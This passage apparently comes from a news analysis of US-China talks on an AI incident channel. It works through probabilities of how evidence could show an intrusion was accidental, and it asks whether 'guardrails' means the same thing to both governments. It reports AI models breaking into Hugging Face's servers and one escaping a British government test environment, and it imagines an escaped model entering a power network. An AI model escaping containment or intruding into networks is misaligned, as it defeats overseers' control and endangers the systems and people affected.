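The Americans emphasized a tool for emergencies. The Chinese version begins with what sounds like a complaint about export controls. The phrase "misuse and abuse" covers what people do with AI, which was also Chen's main worry. Neither account mentions slowing down. An American could conclude that Beijing had agreed to discuss AI escaping control, while a Chinese official could conclude that Washington had agreed to treat China less like an enemy.

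An incident channel would still be worth having. Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment in August. If an escaped American model entered a Chinese power company's network, Chen's ministry might well assume it was an attack.

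A reassuring message alone wouldn't help much. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington would call it an accident 95 per cent of the time when it was one and 90 per cent of the time when it wasn't, that message would lower their estimate only to 69 per cent. Suppose Washington also sends detailed computer records, which it could produce for 80 per cent of real accidents but could fake for only 20 per cent of attacks. Judging by the records alone, Chinese officials would lower their estimate from 70 to 37 per cent. To make the channel useful, the governments would have to agree in advance on what evidence to share, and each would worry about revealing secrets.

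Trump used the phrase "joint guardrails" after he met Xi in November. It sounds closer to the American account of September than to the Chinese one, and to an American it suggests limits that protect both sides. But in March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said that Washington's talk of guardrails for the relationship meant that China shouldn't respond when Americans slandered or attacked it. Beijing may have changed its mind since, and the risks of AI are a different subject, but neither government has published enough detail to show that they mean the same thing by "guardrails".
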